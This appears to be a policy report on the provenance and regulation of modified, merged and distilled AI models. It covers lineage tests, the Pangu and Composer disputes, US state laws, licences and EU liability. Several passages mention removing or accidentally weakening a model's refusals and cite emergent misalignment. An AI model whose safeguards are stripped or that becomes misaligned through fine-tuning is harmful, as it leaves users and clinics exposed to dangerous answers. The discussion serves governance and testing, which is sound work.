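A green share of 54% over 2,000 contexts gives 0.0017. The tester needs the key and the student's answers, though access to the student's weights makes the test more efficient.

In an experiment on school arithmetic, the older scheme gave a p-value of 0.09 and the new one gave 0.01, with the teacher equally accurate under both. A model that had not learned from the teacher would get 0.01 or lower in about one test in a hundred, so this is decent evidence but not conclusive. Stronger marks are easier to detect but make the teacher's answers worse. The mark also weakens as the share of unmarked text in the training data grows. This matters in practice because a company would probably mark only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, and D might mix those with others.

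A similar trade-off appears in robot control. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) describes a well-hidden mark that disappeared when a student model learned from the marked robot's actions. A cruder, repetitive mark partly survived, with detection scores of 0.74 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A company can't add a mark to answers it has already sold, so a tester has to look for patterns that occur naturally in the teacher's answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better a student predicts a possible teacher's answers than an earlier version of the student did. The tester needs that earlier version and the token probabilities from both versions. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, trained students on three known teachers. The method picked the right teacher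 from four candidates for all 19 students they kept. When they applied it to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek-R1.

Picking the right teacher from a list is easier than recognising that the teacher isn't on it. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Rawat's method on 19 students trained on mathematics, with the real teacher removed from the list. It wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 3 cases, and in 10 when they set its threshold without using any students of the removed teacher.

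Jang and colleagues propose a method that needs only text. It converts each answer to a sequence of parts of speech, counts runs of three to five, and checks whether the student model's patterns are unusually close to one candidate teacher's. When the candidates included the real teacher, the method identified it for 18 of 19 mathematics students and 15 of 19 conversation students. When the real teacher was removed, the method did not match any student to a candidate. That is encouraging, but even with 19 independent trials and no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 15%.

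Jang and colleagues also tested 12 public models that other groups had built on DeepSeek's R1 students, mostly by further reinforcement learning. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, so later training doesn't always remove the traces. However, the method had to choose from ten candidates in this test, and R1 was always one of them. Adding close relatives of the teacher to the list made exact identification much less reliable, and enough further fine-tuning could hide the original teacher. They warn against treating a match as conclusive, or the lack of one as proof that the developer didn't use the teacher.

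### Applying the tests to B, C and D

| | Comparing weights | Comparing answers | Looking for a teacher's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's fine-tune | Should find the link to A | Will probably find it | Useful only if B trained on another model's answers |
| C's merge | Should find the link to A, but can't name the parents | No published result | No published result |
| D's student | Finds no link to the closed teacher | Not designed for this | May identify the teacher |

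The entry for C's merge is partly an inference, because none of these studies tested an averaged merge. Averaging two versions of A's model keeps the units in A's order, so the weight test should still work. The closest published case is StripedHyena-7B, whose developers combined some layers from Mistral-7B with new ones. Zhu and colleagues could tell which parts the two models probably shared. To name C's other parents, a tester would have to compare the merge with every candidate and look for that candidate's specific changes to A's weights.

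If D started from an open-weight model, comparing weights would reveal that model, even though it says nothing about the teacher.

### Pangu and Composer

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later an account called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that the model had an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese outlet TMTPost, says the main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters, and a Qwen team copyright notice left in Huawei's code.

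Huawei denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code, which could explain the copyright notice even if no weights were copied. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

The published evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The correlation of 0.927 means little without correlations for many pairs of unrelated models to compare it with, because it isn't a p-value. Both models' weights are public, so an independent laboratory could get much better evidence by running Zhu and colleagues' second test, which can compare models of different sizes and designs.

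In March 2026, users noticed references to Kimi in Composer 2, a new model from the AI coding software company Cursor, and asked for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base.

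A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the base model's, or nine times the EU's one-third threshold. None of these studies tested a model after nearly that much further training, so a statistical test might have missed the model's origin, which users found by reading a name.

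### What a hub or a regulator could rely on

Comparing weights is reliable enough for a hub to use now on ordinary uploads. Checking Hugging Face's 3,000 or so new models a day against 50 popular base models would take 150,000 comparisons. Counting every p-value below 0.05 as a match would produce about 7,500 false matches a day. A limit of 10^-12 would produce practically none and would still detect the related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' study. The hub could then fill in an empty base-model field with the model's probable family and ask the uploader to correct any mistake.

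Comparing models' answers is too error-prone to justify automatic labels or penalties. It could still give a regulator a reason to demand a closed model's weights or training records, which could establish where the model came from.

The best proof against a modifier who denies everything would be a match on the test that withstands shuffling, run by an independent laboratory that also publishes its results for unrelated models. The accuser would also need dated files, because the test doesn't show which company copied the other, or whether both built on a third company's model. A failure to find a match would prove much less, because a determined modifier might have disguised the weights in a way that nobody has tested.

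Proving distillation is harder. Without training records, the most convincing evidence would be a planted mark, if the teacher's owner had deposited the key with a third party beforehand. An owner who could choose the key afterwards might try a thousand keys and expect about one to give a p-value of 0.001 or lower by chance. Natural grammatical habits are weaker evidence, partly because a student can also pick them up from another student or from the web.

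## US statutes, licences and liability for derivatives

Proof that B's or C's model comes from A's is useful only if someone is then legally responsible for that model. Outside the EU AI Act, responsibility depends on US state laws about the most powerful models, the contracts that come with model weights or outputs, and the law on compensation for people who are harmed.

### State laws on frontier models

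California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier models, which their laws define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A's model was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of that, so these laws don't cover it or the versions that B and C made. To see how the clauses on derivatives work, suppose instead that A's model had been trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, that B and C modified it as before, and that D bought its answers from a closed model of similar size.

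California's legislature first tried to set a threshold for modified models in 2024. Its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have treated a model "created by fine-tuning a covered model" as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Even a developer fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters would have needed about 71 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold.

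Below that line, a fine-tuned copy remained a derivative of the original, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained. A copy changed in other ways after training was also a derivative, which would probably include C's merge. The bill barred developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. D's student was neither, because nobody made it by changing a covered model's weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and none of the three laws that states have passed since has a separate category for derivatives.

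California's replacement, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A California State Assembly committee analysis called it "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law deals with modification only in how it counts compute. The law firm Latham & Watkins considers the threshold definitions in all three states materially identical, so New York's wording can illustrate California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model.

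This stops a developer from staying under the threshold by training in stages. It works less well when someone else does the second stage. If the count for B's model includes A's training run, B has a frontier model. But New York's duties apply to a frontier developer, meaning a person who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. B and C used far less than that, so neither qualifies. D doesn't qualify either, because the count excludes the teacher's training.

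The same wording leaves a gap like the one in the EU guidelines, because two companies can together train a model past the threshold of 10^26 FLOP without either using that much compute itself.

### Who develops a modified model in Illinois

Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act defines a frontier developer as "a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" using enough computing power to meet the threshold. It omits New York's phrase about what the person "has used", so someone could argue that B qualifies because it trained a model whose total training compute is over 10^26 operations. That would be a strange result for a start-up that added so little, and a court would probably hesitate to accept it.

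On 19 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), under which the original developer would not count as the frontier developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version". That person would count only if they met the definition for that version. Two days later she filed another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) that deleted both provisions, and the enacted text doesn't include them.

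Legislators gave no reason for the deletion. Perhaps they thought the general definition already led to the same result, or wanted to match California and New York. They may also have been unwilling to release original developers from all responsibility for derivatives. As enacted, the Illinois law has no express rule on who is the developer of a modified model.

The original developer still has duties when it publishes weights. In both New York and Illinois, deploying a model includes making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it does this. If it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. That assessment covers risk to which its own deployment might materially contribute, so a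 sensible one would consider what people who modify the model could foreseeably do.

The duties become vaguer after release. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident involving "its frontier models" within 72 hours, but it isn't clear whether B's version still counts as one of A's models. These incidents include unauthorised modification of the weights that results in death or injury. For an open-weight model, whether a modification was unauthorised may depend on the licence.

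### New York's lost clause on distillation

New York came closest to regulating distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a second kind of frontier model, one "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a compute cost above $5 million. The 2026 amendment replaced the article containing that definition, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the distillation clause is gone from the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

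The duties would probably not have applied to D anyway. Its small model is unlikely to have cost $5 million to train, and the duties covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The clause would have mattered more to a company like DeepSeek, whose stated cost of $5.6 million for V3 is just over the $5 million threshold. Even then, somebody would have had to prove distillation, and the company would also have had to meet the $100 million test.

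The definition was narrow too. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that trains a smaller model to have similar or equivalent abilities. Reinforcement learning with the teacher model as grader, the method that worked best for Hong and colleagues, isn't normally supervised learning. Many student models also fall well short of their teachers, so their developers could have disputed that the abilities were "similar or equivalent".

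The amendment removed a requirement that was more useful for B and C. The 2025 text required a large developer to describe how it tested whether its model could "be modified", or used to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Such testing is close to the worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The new list of what a developer's framework must cover includes dangerous capabilities, safeguards and outside assessment, but it does not require developers to test what modification could do.

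### Licences that follow the weights

A licence applies however much compute B uses, so it can bind B even when no statute does. Some licences let B copy and change A's weights only if B attaches the same restrictions to any version it publishes. C accepts those restrictions by using B's model, and must also pass them on. Google's terms for Gemma 3 work this way, but the Apache 2.0 licence, which many open-weight developers use, does not.

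| | Gemma terms | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | A list of prohibited uses, including attempts to get round safety filters | None |
| What a modifier must pass on | The agreement, its use restrictions and a notice of changes | The licence, existing notices and a notice of changes |
| Model trained on outputs | Counts as a derivative if the aim is to make it perform like Gemma | Not mentioned |
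| After a breach | Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model and its derivatives | The copyright permission doesn't cover copying that breaks the conditions |

If A had used terms like Gemma's, the "apache-2.0" label on C's Hugging Face page would be wrong, and someone who removed the model's refusals would risk losing the right to use it. Removing the refusals doesn't breach any condition of Apache 2.0. Neither licence requires B or C to test anything before publishing.

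Uncertainty over whether copyright protects model weights also weakens the chain of restrictions. A training program calculates the weights, and US copyright requires a human author. If weights have no copyright, the licence is only a contract, which normally binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who downloads C's wrongly labelled merge has not agreed to A's terms.

Evidence on compliance is mostly indirect and comes from derivatives on Hugging Face whose licences differ from their parents'. Some of those changes were lawful, since a permissive licence lets a modifier choose new terms for its own work. But changing Gemma's terms to MIT usually isn't lawful, and models relicensed that way were still online when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot. Modifiers may have little to fear, since a developer that wants people to build on its models has a commercial reason not to sue them.

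Attribution terms may be easier to enforce, because customers can see whether a product displays the required name. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5, the largest commercial products built on the model must display its name. Users traced Cursor's Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5, but Cursor wasn't necessarily in breach, since it could have had a separate agreement with Moonshot.

### Terms that forbid training rival models

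D's obligations come from the terms it accepted when it opened an account, because it never downloaded the closed model's weights. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms include a similar ban. If D's model competes with the closed model, D has probably broken its contract.

Winning a lawsuit over that is harder. The developer has to identify the account holder, which is difficult if the account was fraudulent, and then show that D trained on the answers. It also has to quantify its loss, even though D paid for every answer. If D bought the answers from a data supplier, as SenseTime allegedly did, D may have no contract with the developer. The developer may also be unable to collect a judgment against a company in another country.

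In the US, federal copyright law might also override the contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, the social media company, against Bright Data, which had copied public posts from X's site. He held that X couldn't use state law to create a private copyright system over material it didn't own. But the case was about scraping, and a court might treat a paying customer's promise differently.

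Copyright itself looks even less promising. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a work needs a human author, so many of the answers D bought may have no copyright. OpenAI's terms also give the customer any rights OpenAI has in the output. Even if some of the answers were protected, D could argue that training on them was fair use. A judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but did not extend that ruling to its library of pirated copies. Trade secret law may be more useful against someone who extracts hidden reasoning, which the developer has tried to keep secret, but it is hard to apply to answers that the developer sells to anyone.

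A successful claim would compensate the closed model's developer. It wouldn't tell D's customers whether D's model refuses dangerous requests.

### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Suppose a clinic gives a child the wrong dose because of an output from B's model, and the child is hurt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, the injured person has to show a defect, the damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

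The family would sue under national law, because the directive doesn't bind B by itself. Member states have until the same date to write it into their law. If a country is late, the family generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, though courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. A version of the clinic model that B released in October 2026 stays under the old rules.

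Hacker and Holweg explain in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that, under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. The modifier isn't liable for a defect in a part that the modification didn't affect. The period after which claims expire restarts for the modified product.

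The exception for unaffected parts suits a car with new brakes but is hard to apply to a neural network, because even a small adapter can affect answers on subjects its maker never considered. B would struggle to show that the fault was in a part of the model it left alone, so it would have to compare how the original and modified models behave.

B may count as a manufacturer even if it hasn't substantially modified anything. The directive's ordinary definition covers anyone who develops a product or presents themselves as its maker by putting their own name on it. If B sells a clinic chatbot under its own brand, it would find it hard to deny being the chatbot's manufacturer, however little fine-tuning it did. The rule on modifiers matters more if B only publishes altered weights for others to build on.

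The directive's exception for free and open-source software could protect C. It covers software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a merge probably isn't liable under the directive. But if a company builds C's free merge into software that it sells to clinics, the company is also responsible for defects in the merge. A model under a licence with use restrictions, like Gemma's, might not qualify for the exception at all, because users must be able to use and modify free and open-source software freely.

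Disclaimers don't help B against the family either. Most licences, including Apache 2.0, provide the model "as is", but the directive doesn't let a manufacturer exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. Being small is no defence, as Hacker and Holweg stress, even though the AI Act gives small firms lighter duties.

### Should "provider" and "manufacturer" coincide?

Hacker and Holweg, a law professor and a professor of operations management, argue that a new provider under the AI Act should also be a new manufacturer under the directive, in a "one-to-one mapping". They start from the directive's definition of a substantial modification, which uses the threshold in product safety law where one exists.

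The EU's general safety rules for consumer products define substantial modification, but it is unclear whether they cover software sold separately from a device. The AI Act's definition should take priority because that law is more specific to AI. Using it would also avoid applying one test to a model inside a toy and another to the same model on a website. A modifier that becomes a provider under the AI Act would then know that it is also a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, provided that it meets the directive's other conditions.

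The argument is persuasive when a company's changes are large enough to make it responsible to regulators, because it can hardly object if an injured customer holds it responsible too. The argument is less persuasive for smaller changes. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification concerns AI systems, mainly high-risk ones that have gone through an official assessment, so it doesn't obviously set a threshold for general-purpose models. Without a threshold, the directive's own test applies, which is whether an unforeseen change created a new hazard or increased the risk. B's model could meet that test just by giving worse advice.

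The choice of test matters a great deal if the definitions of "provider" and "manufacturer" must match. B isn't a provider under the Commission's one-third rule. If that meant B wasn't a manufacturer either, a family harmed by weights B had published might have a claim only against A, and A could answer that the fault didn't exist when it released its model. Hacker and Holweg avoid this result because their test for modifications is based on risk as well as compute. Their mapping between the two concepts is much less attractive when combined with the Commission's rule alone.

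Distillation is simpler for them because they treat a student as a new model, which makes D both its provider and its manufacturer. Calling D the manufacturer seems right even if its model is too narrow or too small to be a general-purpose model under the AI Act. But D would then be a manufacturer without being a provider of such a model, which is another reason to treat providers as manufacturers without assuming the reverse.

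### Tracing the fault

Hacker and Holweg would divide liability between A and B by running the original model to see whether it makes the same mistake. If it doesn't do so to a statistically significant extent, the modification must be the cause and only B is liable. If the original does make the mistake, A is liable. If both contributed, the family can claim the whole amount from either, and A and B settle the shares between themselves.

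Suppose that in a test of 1,000 dosing questions, A's model gives a dangerous answer 5 times and B's 40 times. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large, so the fault is B's. If A's model instead fails 30 times, the gap is less conclusive, because two equally good models would still differ by at least 10 in A's favour about 11% of the time. Even if the gap is real, A's unchanged model would be expected to fail three-quarters as often as B's. The test can't show whether A's model would also have made the error that hurt a particular child.

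Under the test, A also escapes liability too easily in one situation. Researchers have known since 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer that publishes weights can foresee this. Hacker and Holweg cite an Ohio case from the 1990s in which the court wrote that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect. A's unmodified model might pass every test and still be defective in this sense if A could have made its safeguards sturdier at reasonable cost, or at least warned modifiers to test for weakened refusals.

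The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. If B's model defames a doctor or treats patients differently by race, national law governs the claim, and the claimant usually has to prove fault. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to use the AI Act's duties as a guide to reasonable care. They also cite a 2013 German judgment that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. By the same reasoning, C might have to act if someone reports that its merge repeatedly accuses a real person of a crime, even though C trained nothing.

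Discrimination law is stricter because it doesn't require fault. Hacker and Holweg would hold A liable for a modified model's discrimination only if A's original produces the same or very similar results. In that case, B could recover from A what it paid the victim. B should therefore keep the exact version of A's model it started from, along with its test results for both models. If A later replaces or withdraws the file, B may have no other way to show that the problem existed before B modified the model.

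## Proposals to divide duties between original developers and modifiers

After an accident, A and B can compare their models to work out who should pay. A clinic would be safer if someone made that comparison before the clinic bought the chatbot, but current law rarely requires it. Researchers have proposed several rules that would require or encourage it. Most of these researchers accept that neither A nor B can do all the testing alone, but they disagree about which changes should give B duties and how much A should do about modifiers it has never dealt with.

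### Duties on A first, and on some modifiers later

Williams and colleagues compare three options for the EU and the UK. A government could regulate modifiers, regulate original developers, or rely on guidance and the courts.

If it regulated modifiers, an authority could act directly against someone who publishes a dangerous version, and honest modifiers would know what the law expected. But the rules would cover a large number of small developers. Some would give up, and others would ignore rules that they didn't expect anyone to enforce. The number of possible modifiers was growing fast even in 2023, when Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, went from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000. (Not all of them would have modified anything.)

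Original developers are fewer and richer than modifiers, and many already take some of the steps a law might require. But rules that applied only to original developers would give an authority no power over modifiers, and companies could exploit this. For example, a company barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on that data. Guidance is quick to issue, but people can ignore it, and courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm.

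Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now. They also recommend that any government regulating original developers require them to deal with modification, and that duties on modifiers come later, if modified models keep causing harm.

Under this approach, the original developer would have to identify which modifications could make the risk unacceptable, and guard against them where feasible. Williams and colleagues list seven kinds of measure that a law could require, and acknowledge that many would be impractical for open models. The last column shows how practical each measure would be for those models.

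| Measure | If A's model is closed | If A has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test likely modifications before release | Possible | Possible |
| Leave a safety margin for modifications | Possible | Possible |
| Tell modifiers what the model can and can't do | Possible | Possible |
| Forbid risky modifications in the licence | Possible, and A can close accounts | Possible, but hard to enforce |
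| Vet people who want to modify the model | Possible | Only at the first download |
| Monitor modifications and cut off access | Possible | Not possible |
| Cap fine-tuning, for example at 10% of the original compute | Possible | Not possible |

The safety margin allows for modifiers who get a higher score from the model than A did in its own tests. In the earlier invented example, an absolute rule set the limit at 60. If A's fine-tuned version scored 53, then with a 10-point margin A would treat the score as 63 and withhold the weights.

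For modifiers, Williams and colleagues sketch a test with three questions:

1. **Do the rules already cover the original model?** If they don't, the modifier has no duties.
2. **Did the modifier deliberately or knowingly change the model's safeguards in a significant way?** If so, the modifier has duties.
3. **Does the modifier have any other reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk?** One reason would be a warning from the original developer. Others would be a large improvement at tasks in dangerous fields, or heavy use of compute. The compute level could start at 10% of the threshold that brings original models under the rules.

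A modifier with duties would register with an authority and explain what it had changed and what it planned to do with the model. It would then have to show that the risk was acceptable or that it had controlled the risk, for example by showing that the original developer's safety case still held. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The authority could exempt modifiers if the original developer had shown that its model couldn't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

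The result for B depends on the compute threshold at which the rules start to apply. If it is 10^25 FLOP, the rules don't cover A's model, and B and C have no duties. If it is 10^23 FLOP, the rules cover A's model, and the threshold for modifiers would be 10^22 FLOP. B used 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about one twenty-fourth of the modifier threshold. A company that further trained A's model on 100 billion tokens would exceed that threshold.

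The weak point is the word "knowingly". B weakens its model's refusals by accident and finds out only if it runs a test. A modifier could therefore avoid duties by not testing its model. The AI Office's April 2025 draft applied one of its conditions to modifiers who "knew or should have known" the relevant figure, and similar wording would help here.

### Lessons from drugs and aircraft

Other industries also have to decide when a changed product needs a new assessment. A generic drug maker doesn't have to repeat all the original research but must show that its product is equivalent to the brand-name drug. In the US, that includes having the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could similarly show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original.

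The comparison works for refusals but not for much else, because B wants a model that knows more about medicine, not an equivalent one. The European rules for changing an approved drug are a better comparison. A company can make minor changes and notify the regulator, but it needs approval for a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. AI regulators would need a way to tell minor changes from major ones, and they couldn't simply use the size of the training run.

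Aviation comes closer to B's situation because outside companies often modify aircraft that they didn't build. A company that designs new wingtips to save fuel, for example, needs a supplemental type certificate, and to get one it must show how the wingtips affect the whole aircraft. A very extensive redesign may need a new certificate, as if it were a new type of aircraft. By the same logic, B should test the model's refusals even though it only meant to teach the model medicine.

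Once thousands of people have copied a model file, nobody can recall it, so AI regulators cannot withdraw a badly modified model the way aviation regulators can ground a badly modified aircraft.

Food law is a useful model for record-keeping. EU food businesses must know who supplied each product and which businesses they supplied it to. On a model hub, B can easily name A's model and the exact version it used, but identifying who received B's own model is much harder because anyone may download the weights, often without giving a name.

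### A scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg consider two simple rules for deciding when a modifier becomes a provider under the EU AI Act. One would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless thorough tests showed otherwise, but such tests would be expensive for small firms. The other would treat every modification below a compute threshold as minor, which would miss small changes with large effects.

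They propose combining compute with what they call consequence scanning. A modifier would become a provider if it used more than a third of the original compute, or if a scan showed that its change could create a major new risk. The scan asks whom the change could affect and how. It borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, a method that many industries use to work out how a product or process could fail. In a common version of that method, people rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings. With invented ratings, B's scan might look like this:

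| Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for a child | 10 | 3 | 7 | 210 |
| Fewer refusals of harmful requests | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 |
| Out-of-date name for a common drug | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |

This helps B decide what to test first, but the numbers are guesses. If B assumed that doctors would easily spot a wrong dose and changed the 7 to a 2, the score would fall from 210 to 60. Hacker and Holweg don't set a score at which a risk becomes major.

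In their examples, a company that fine-tunes a model on news reports about named people becomes a provider because it should expect the model to make false accusations, while a company that uses ordinary industrial data usually doesn't. If a chatbot endangers workers by looking up out-of-date maintenance instructions, they wouldn't normally treat its maker as the provider of a model, even though someone might die, because the fault lies in the choice of documents and liability law can deal with that.

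B would probably count as a provider, since bad medical advice is a foreseeable consequence of training a model for clinics. B might still avoid that status, because Hacker and Holweg would call a modification insubstantial if it reduces several risks and worsens only one, provided that the reduced risks matter most for the model's purpose. B could argue that more accurate medical answers outweigh weaker refusals, though people who download the weights for other purposes might disagree.

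At present, a modifier either becomes a provider or has no duties for the model. Hacker and Holweg also want the EU to replace this rule with two intermediate sets of duties, to keep the duties proportionate and reduce the burden of compliance where appropriate. After a substantial modification, the modifier would have to evaluate the risks in proportion to the change before release. After a minor one, it would only have to scan for consequences and document the result. Small firms could use templates and codes of conduct.

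A scan can also miss effects that nobody expects. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason not to rely on compute, but it is also a problem for scanning. B could look through a billion tokens of respectable medical text and see no reason to expect weaker refusals. Testing the model with 200 harmful requests would reveal the change and cost very little, so it would make sense to require that test whatever the scan shows.

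### Running the same tests on every version

Hacker and Holweg propose dividing the testing through what they call federated compliance. The original developer tests its model on standard benchmarks. The modifier runs the same tests on its own version, compares the results, and adds tests for the intended use, such as use in clinics. Each later modifier follows the same steps, however many there are.

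Each modifier should compare their version with the original model as well as with its immediate parent. Suppose developer A's original model fails to refuse 2% of harmful requests, B's modified version 5%, C's modification of B's version 8%, and the next version 11%. Each version is only 3 percentage points worse than its parent, but the last is 9 points worse than the original.

This requires a reliable copy of the original. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers deposit unmodified models. If A, the original developer, hadn't deposited its model and someone sued over a derivative, the court would presume that A's original was at fault unless A showed otherwise, which it could do by letting a neutral expert examine the model in confidence. The presumption would need new legislation. It would put more pressure on developers of closed models than on A, which has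 already published its weights and would lose nothing by depositing a copy.

Federated compliance would work less well for catastrophic risks, because the modifier can't run the original developer's most sensitive tests itself. The original developer or a public body would have to run them on the modifier's behalf.

### Sharing information after release

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) focus more on what happens after release. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run platforms that offer other developers' models, supported the project, but CERRE says its funders aren't responsible for the contents.

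They argue for "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law shouldn't favour one way of dividing up the work of building AI. The AI Act assumes that a model passes from its developer to a company that builds a system, and then to a user. C's merge of two other people's models doesn't fit that sequence, and neither does a hub that hosts all three. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that if the boundary between a model and a system is unclear, two companies may do the same compliance work, or neither may do it.

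Meyers and colleagues would let the law make one party mainly responsible before release, to avoid duplication. After release, they consider fixed roles counterproductive because harm can come from unexpected places. They would instead require everyone in the chain to share whatever the others need to meet their own duties and deal with the harm.

They identify real gaps in the current rules. Suppose a nurse notices that B's chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose. If the chatbot counts as a high-risk system and the incident is serious, the clinic must tell B at once. B must then report it to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about it. But the Act doesn't require anyone to tell A, which might recognise a fault in the original model. If A discovers the fault first, it doesn't have to warn B. Even the developer of a model with systemic risk, which must report serious incidents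 to the authorities, has no specific duty to tell companies that build on the model.

Meyers and colleagues suggest a shared database with a standard form for reporting incidents. Cybersecurity already has a public list that numbers each known software flaw, and American aviation has a central system for exchanging safety reports. Developers would get time to fix a fault before others published the details. Hubs could pass on warnings. This would be especially useful for open weights, because A has no list of its users, but Hugging Face can see which pages name A's model as a parent.

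This could work badly if everyone had a duty to share information and each waited for someone else to act. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't specify what happens to a company that withholds information. They call for clearer enforcement and a way to settle disputes, but leave the details to regulators.

They also want the AI Office to rethink its compute thresholds, and suggest the number of users as one alternative, which they consider easier to measure and harder to manipulate. That may be true of a closed model, but the original developer of an open-weight model can count downloads, not the people using each copy. A model could also be dangerous with a single skilled user.

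### Proposals from 2026

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Safety Card that stays with a model as people modify it. Under this proposal, modifiers should retest the model after any fine-tuning, even if the change seems minor, and at least spot-check the most important safety cases. They should then record their changes and mark which parts of the card are still valid. For example, a modifier could write that the original developer's biology results need new tests but the description of the model's design still holds.

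A longer model card that includes test results would be more useful than a typical one and takes little extra work. But about a third of the models on Hugging Face have no card, and their uploaders are probably no more likely to write a longer one. A hub could require the card, though it would still have to check whether anyone had run the tests.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computing hardware to the records of what the system did. A company registered as the owner of the finished system wouldn't automatically become responsible for layers it can't control. This would protect a clinic that buys a chatbot. Control is a less helpful test for models with open weights, because a modifier can change any of the original developer's weights but understands very little of what they do.

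### Who would do what

The table assumes that the rules cover A's model and that B and C distribute theirs commercially.

| | Williams and colleagues | Hacker and Holweg | Meyers and colleagues | Safety Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | A, including likely modifications. B and C if they have reason to suspect a serious risk | A tests the original. B and C scan, and test if their change is substantial. D tests its own model | One lead party before release, for example the company selling the finished system | B and C, with at least a spot check |
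| Who documents? | A informs modifiers. B and C register if they have duties | A, B, C and D, each for its own work | Everyone shares what the others need | Each modifier updates the card |
| Who reports incidents? | B and C tell A, under voluntary guidance | B and C monitor their models if they materially changed the risk | Everyone shares information, with the authorities and with each other | Not in its advice to modifiers |
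| Who pays for harm? | Existing liability law decides | Whoever's model caused it, or both | Left open, with a warning about blame-shifting | Not in its advice to modifiers |

Under the first proposal, B has no duties if it unknowingly weakened its model's refusals. Under the second, B probably has to test its model, but it can't afford specialists in biological weapons. Under the third, B can be the lead party if it sells a chatbot. If B only publishes weights, the lead party may be a software company that knows even less about how A and B trained the model.

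C is easier to overlook. C knows little about the two parent models' training data, so its scan of consequences would be mostly guesswork. If C is a hobbyist who gives the merge away, C may have no duties under the AI Act. A company that later puts the merge into a product could then be the first with any duty to test it. The Safety Card includes a request that C test the merge, but C can ignore it.

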